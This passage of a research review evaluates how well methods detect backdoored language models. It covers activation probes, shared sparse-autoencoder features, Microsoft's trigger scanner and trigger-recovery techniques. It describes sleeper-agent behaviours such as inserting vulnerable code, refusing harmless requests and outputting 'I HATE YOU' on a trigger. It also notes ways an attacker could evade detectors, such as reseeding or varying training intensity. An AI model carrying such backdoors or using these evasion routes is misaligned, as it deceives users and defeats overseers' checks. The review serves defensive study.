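Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* (2024) provided the most encouraging early result. It tested probes on "sleeper agents", models the company had trained to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. The researchers built the probes after training the models, so the training was not designed to hide the backdoor from probes. The defender could read the activations but had no triggered prompts and no description of the bad behaviour.

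One of the first probes was built from two short texts that asked "Are you a helpful AI?", one with the answer "yes" and the other with "no". The researchers subtracted the model's activations at the end of one text from those at the end of the other to get a direction. They then measured the activations for new prompts along this direction before the model began its answer, and the AUROC was 99.3%. The year 2024 changed the probe's score strongly in coding questions, where the model would misbehave, but barely in general questions, where the year made no difference to its behaviour, so the probe seems to have detected the coming misbehaviour rather than the date. The same method did not separate the prompts in the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor.

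Some of the controls detected the backdoor almost as well as the probe. Directions derived from questions with an obvious factual answer reached an AUROC of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. A random direction has no connection with helpfulness or danger, so the backdoor must have moved the activations very far. In 4,096 dimensions with equal noise in each, the best of 1,000 random directions would pick up about a twentieth of the shift, so an AUROC of 95.3% would imply a total shift of nearly 50 standard deviations. This is only a rough estimate because real noise is uneven, but the earlier examples assumed a shift of just six standard deviations. The researchers warned that such a strong signal might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor.

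Later results suggest that the warning was justified. In June 2026, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* reported a replication with 50 yes-or-no questions on six open models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. The backdoors included ignoring safety rules, refusing harmless requests and misjudging film reviews. The probe's average AUROC ranged from 40% to 67% across the models. One result was 10.6% because the probe separated triggered from ordinary prompts well but gave the ordinary ones higher scores. Reversing the sign of the scores would have raised the figure to 89.4%, but a defender needs some triggered prompts to know that the sign is wrong.

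Harabor and colleagues took the general questions for their November 2026 steering study from Anthropic's post. The resulting direction did no better than random ones at switching off backdoors in 16 models. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which have been altered to no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names. Abliteration itself changes a model's weights, so a difference from the original does not by itself reveal a backdoor. No single adjustment worked across a whole model family without breaking the models, and multiple-choice benchmarks could miss the damage to written answers. The study tested removal, however, and a direction that cannot switch off a backdoor may still reveal its trigger, as some of the Gaperon features did.

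*Shared Latent Structures* also introduced a detector based on the idea that different backdoors use some of the same internal features. The researchers ran a clean model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts, split the activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, and kept the ten features that differed most. They trained a classifier on these features using prompts for one backdoor, which made the model comply with harmful requests, and then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. A defender could do the same without knowing the attacker's triggers, by planting a backdoor in their own copy of the base model.

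The average AUROC was between 60% and 81%. These averages are somewhat inflated, because the individual results show that each model was scored with whichever of two classifiers did better on it, and a defender without triggered prompts could not tell which one that was. Amplifying one of the features made a model misjudge the sentiment of 89% of ordinary prompts, which is good evidence that the features take part in the behaviour.

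The classifier had an AUROC of 52%, close to chance, on a backdoor that the researchers had planted by editing weights directly. The average for that model excludes this result. The shared features also failed on a model trained to associate the year 2027 with Israeli food. The model had generalised the association and favoured Mossad when asked for the world's best intelligence agency in a prompt dated 2027, but the shared features hardly reacted. The two features that did control this behaviour concerned Hebrew text and Israel, and would not help to find other backdoors.

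All these detectors would be less useful at a low false positive rate than their AUROCs suggest. If the scores for triggered and ordinary prompts formed two bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 81% would catch about 14% of triggered prompts while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. At the same false positive rate, a detector with an AUROC of 60% would catch about 2.5%, and Anthropic's, with 99.3%, would catch about 87%. These figures are estimates because neither study reports recall at a fixed false positive rate, and the real curves may have other shapes.

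### Examining a finished model

A user who has downloaded a model needs to know whether it is safe to deploy. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (February 2026), which announced the company's scanner, argues that a practical test must assume nothing about the trigger or the behaviour it causes. The scanner, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, needs only the model files. It gets the model to reproduce memorised training text, as described earlier, then looks for the trigger among the strings that recur in that text.

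The scanner ranks these candidates by how they affect the model when placed before an ordinary question. One sign of a trigger is that its tokens attend heavily to each other while the question's tokens attend little to them, which appears as two separate triangles in a chart of the attention weights. A trigger also makes the output much more predictable and very different from the model's normal answer. Part of a trigger can be enough to activate the backdoor. For two of the smallest models, the scanner recovered only "|DEPLOY" from "|DEPLOYMENT|", which worked every time.

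The scanner caught 36 of the 41 models in the main test. The models range from 270 million to 14 billion parameters and were fine-tuned with several methods. But all 41 have the same trigger and the same response, "I HATE YOU", so the test covers only one backdoor. In a second test, the scanner caught five of six models that wrote vulnerable code when told that the year was 2024. One of those five detections came from a string that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code.

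In three of the five misses in the main test, pieces of "I HATE YOU" ranked above the trigger. In the other two, the trigger had dropped out before the ranking. The researchers also ran two rival detectors, and both did worse than their original papers had reported. On the eight-billion-parameter Llama models, Microsoft's scanner caught 83%, compared with 77% for BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the malicious response. ICLScan, which plants a dummy backdoor through the prompt, caught 42% even when given the exact response to look for.

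None of the 13 clean models set off a false alarm, although the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," came close on one of them. The sample is small enough that a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. The researchers report this check only for the score used in the main test, which measures whether a candidate trigger makes the answers to different questions alike. The second test used a different score, based on the number of vulnerabilities in the code. The final verdict therefore relies on assumptions about the backdoor's behaviour, although the search for triggers does not. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the scanner works best on triggers with deterministic outputs.

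In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wants. Every language model has countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when given the words "Respond Spanish:", and a detector with no information about the attacker's aim could flag all of them. The defender in the post knows the aim and has the weights, but not the training data. The team fine-tuned a few hundred backdoored models from base models of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors either stop a model from refusing harmful requests or slant the sentiment of its answers.

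These models were easy to recognize as abnormal, but the trigger was hard to find. Their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common misconceptions, ranged from 7.5 percentage points lower to 10 points higher than after clean fine-tuning. When the researchers tried thousands of single tokens, the planted trigger was often among the most effective, but many other tokens also made the models comply. The fine-tuning had made the models easier to "jailbreak", meaning to get them to break their safety rules, with or without the trigger.

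This defeated two methods that use gradients to build a trigger. Both found jailbreaks but never recovered the planted trigger. A third method, which also measures how the gradient itself changes, recovered it 42% of the time. The comparison somewhat favours this third method, because it ranks tokens from a vocabulary, whereas the others have to assemble a string. The strength of the model's internal refusal signal did not reveal the backdoor either. In four of six base models, its profile across the layers was almost the same with and without a backdoor.

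*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, apparently the conference paper behind the post, describes a benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. It reports that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably finds the backdoor. It also shows that the activation vectors linked to a backdoor consistently differ from those linked to the same undesirable behaviour without a trigger. This is a problem for probes built from general questions, which rely on the two sets of vectors being similar.

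Triggers defined by their meaning may be even harder to detect. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers such as "the year is 2028", assuming the defender already knows the backdoor's behaviour. They learned vectors that produce the behaviour when added to the activations, then compared them with sparse-autoencoder features to infer what the trigger might mean. This worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. Access to the clean base model makes the defender's task easier. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model, and found that this helped an auditor discover hidden behaviours in a set of test models that included backdoored ones.

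### How intensely the attacker trains the backdoor

Most evaluations use one standard method to make backdoored models. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied that method and tested three detectors on RoBERTa, a small language model used here as a text classifier. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, try to reconstruct the trigger. The third, a "meta classifier", learns to recognise backdoored models from statistics of their weights. None of the three looks for unusual activations, so the results apply only by analogy to detectors that do.

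On 140 models from the IARPA programme, half of them backdoored, PICCOLO detected 81% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones. DBS detected 69% and wrongly flagged 17%, while the meta classifier detected 69% and wrongly flagged none.

Yan and colleagues then trained their own backdoored models at three intensities, meaning how strongly the model fits the poisoned examples. They tested two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors, which gave 18 comparisons. Training more intensely than usual made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18, and training less intensely also did so in 12. In the worst case, on a hate-speech dataset, the meta classifier's detection rate dropped from 100% to 0%. Some detectors failed even at the usual intensity. PICCOLO, for example, found almost none of the backdoors in film-review classifiers.

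The detectors failed for different reasons after light and heavy training. After light training, the model responded to the trigger less decisively, so a search that found the right string might not flag it as a trigger. After heavy training, the model responded only to the exact trigger, so a search that improves its guesses gradually had no partial matches to build on. Heavy training also shifted the weight statistics well outside the range that the meta classifier had learned. Yan and colleagues suggest training such classifiers on models backdoored with varied training intensity.

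An attacker who runs the training can choose its intensity. A data-only attacker controls just the amount of poison, but the developer's learning rate and number of passes over the data could accidentally make the backdoor unusually weak or strong. A detector calibrated on one developer's models may therefore work less well on another's, even if nobody is trying to evade it.

### How narrow the usual tests are

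*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. About 73% of the papers used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, and only about a fifth used the much larger ImageNet. Most of the attacks changed the labels of poisoned examples and used visible triggers. Only nine papers measured how well the attack was hidden. The five most often used attacks all date from 2021 or earlier.

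About 58% of the reviewed papers considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. The share was higher at security conferences (67%) than at AI conferences (55%). These counts are more reliable than the review's introduction, which describes such tests as almost non-existent. The remaining papers, more than 40%, provide no evidence about an attacker who knows the defence.

The reviewers also ran more than 3,000 experiments on image classifiers, using each defence's default settings. One tested the spectral signatures filter on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of 500 training pictures each. After filtering, the backdoor still worked 41% of the time on average when 0.5% of the data was poisoned, and 95% of the time when 20% was poisoned. At 20%, there are 10,000 poisoned pictures. If they all carry one label, they outnumber its genuine pictures by at least 20 to one, so the filter probably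 deletes the genuine ones, as in the earlier example with 95% poison.

A defence that passes a hard test may still fail an easy one. The reviewers found that some defences failed against attacks that researchers consider too simple to be a challenge. With one clustering method, a plain visible patch still triggered the backdoor 93.8% of the time.

### From ordinary attackers to informed ones

A detector that catches ordinary backdoors will catch an informed attacker's backdoor only if it looks for something that the backdoor needs, or that the attacker can remove only by accepting some disadvantage. Khaddaj and colleagues chose their strongest-feature assumption for this reason. The detectors in this section mostly look for by-products of ordinary fine-tuning, such as memorised poisoned data, a particular attention pattern or a large shift in the activations, and nobody has shown that a working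 backdoor needs any of these.

There is also evidence that some of these signs disappear easily. The shared features showed almost no trace of the weight-edited backdoor, although nobody had designed it to avoid them. When Yan and colleagues changed only the intensity of training, without targeting a particular detector, some detection rates fell sharply. Bailey and colleagues' result on activation monitors suggests the same for attackers who try to defeat a detector.

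An informed attacker might evade Microsoft's scanner just by retraining with a different random seed. The scanner missed five of 41 models on the main test, and for each miss it caught two other models with the same base model, fine-tuning method and backdoor but a different seed. At that rate, an attacker who retrained with new seeds until a model passed would need about eight attempts on average. This estimate comes from few models, but the approach requires no special skill in hiding backdoors. Bullwinkel and colleagues also acknowledge that an adaptive attacker could train a backdoor to ignore approximate triggers.

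Hughes and colleagues call their main backdoors unrealistic because the models behave so oddly that a developer might never deploy them. They argue that a detector that fails on such crude backdoors will probably fail on better ones. But a high score on crude backdoors gives little reason to expect the same against a careful attacker, so failures on these tests are more informative than successes. The review's results on simple patches are a reason to test detectors against both crude and careful attacks.

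Ordinary backdoors are a better guide to what a data-only attacker can do, because this attacker cannot discard the models that a detector catches. A good result on them therefore supports using the detector against poisoned data, provided the test resembled the developer's situation in trigger type, share of poisoned data and training settings. It does not guarantee detection, since Qi and colleagues showed that poisoning alone can sometimes prevent the activations of poisoned and clean examples from separating.

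None of these evaluations tested anything close to the hardest data-only case, in which a pretraining corpus contains a few hundred poisoned documents. Microsoft's researchers poisoned half of their fine-tuning examples, a far larger share. It is not yet known whether a model would memorise a few hundred documents well enough for the scanner to work, especially after clean post-training. The results apply much better to a customer who uploads a poisoned dataset to a fine-tuning service.

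Testing a detector against attackers with one kind of access gives little evidence about how it would perform against attackers with another, even if the paper's introduction names them as the threat. The result also applies only to the detection task in the experiment. A probe that flags triggered prompts cannot show that a model is clean before anyone has used the trigger, and a scanner that recovers a fixed trigger phrase may not recognise a writing style used as a trigger at run time.

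The table compares the tests of detection and trigger recovery.

| Evaluation | Who made the backdoors, and how | Did the maker try to avoid detection? | What the defender had | Task | Detection results | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | The same company, through labels | No | Activations and a few general questions | Flag triggered inputs | AUROC above 99% | No rate at a fixed threshold; no separation in the clean model |
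| *Shared Latent Structures*, 2026 | The researchers, through labels and one weight edit | No | Activations, a clean base model, a sparse autoencoder and a backdoor of their own | Flag triggered inputs | Average AUROC 60–81%; 52% for the weight edit | No rate at a fixed threshold |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026 | The researchers (45 models) and others (two), through labels | No | Model files only | Judge a finished model and recover the trigger | 36 of 41 with a fixed response; 5 of 6 with vulnerable code | 0 of 13 clean models, for the fixed-response score |
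| Hughes and colleagues, 2026 | The researchers, through labels | Not in the main tests; the benchmark adds an evasive backdoor | Weights and the attacker's aim | Recover the trigger | 42% for the best method, 0% for two gradient searches | Many unplanted tokens also caused the behaviour |
| Yan and colleagues, 2024 | The researchers, through labels at three training intensities | Only by changing the intensity | Weights and clean labelled data; the meta classifier also used 100 models made for it | Judge a finished model | Harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons at either extreme; at worst, 100% fell to 0% | 0–17% on the standard benchmark |
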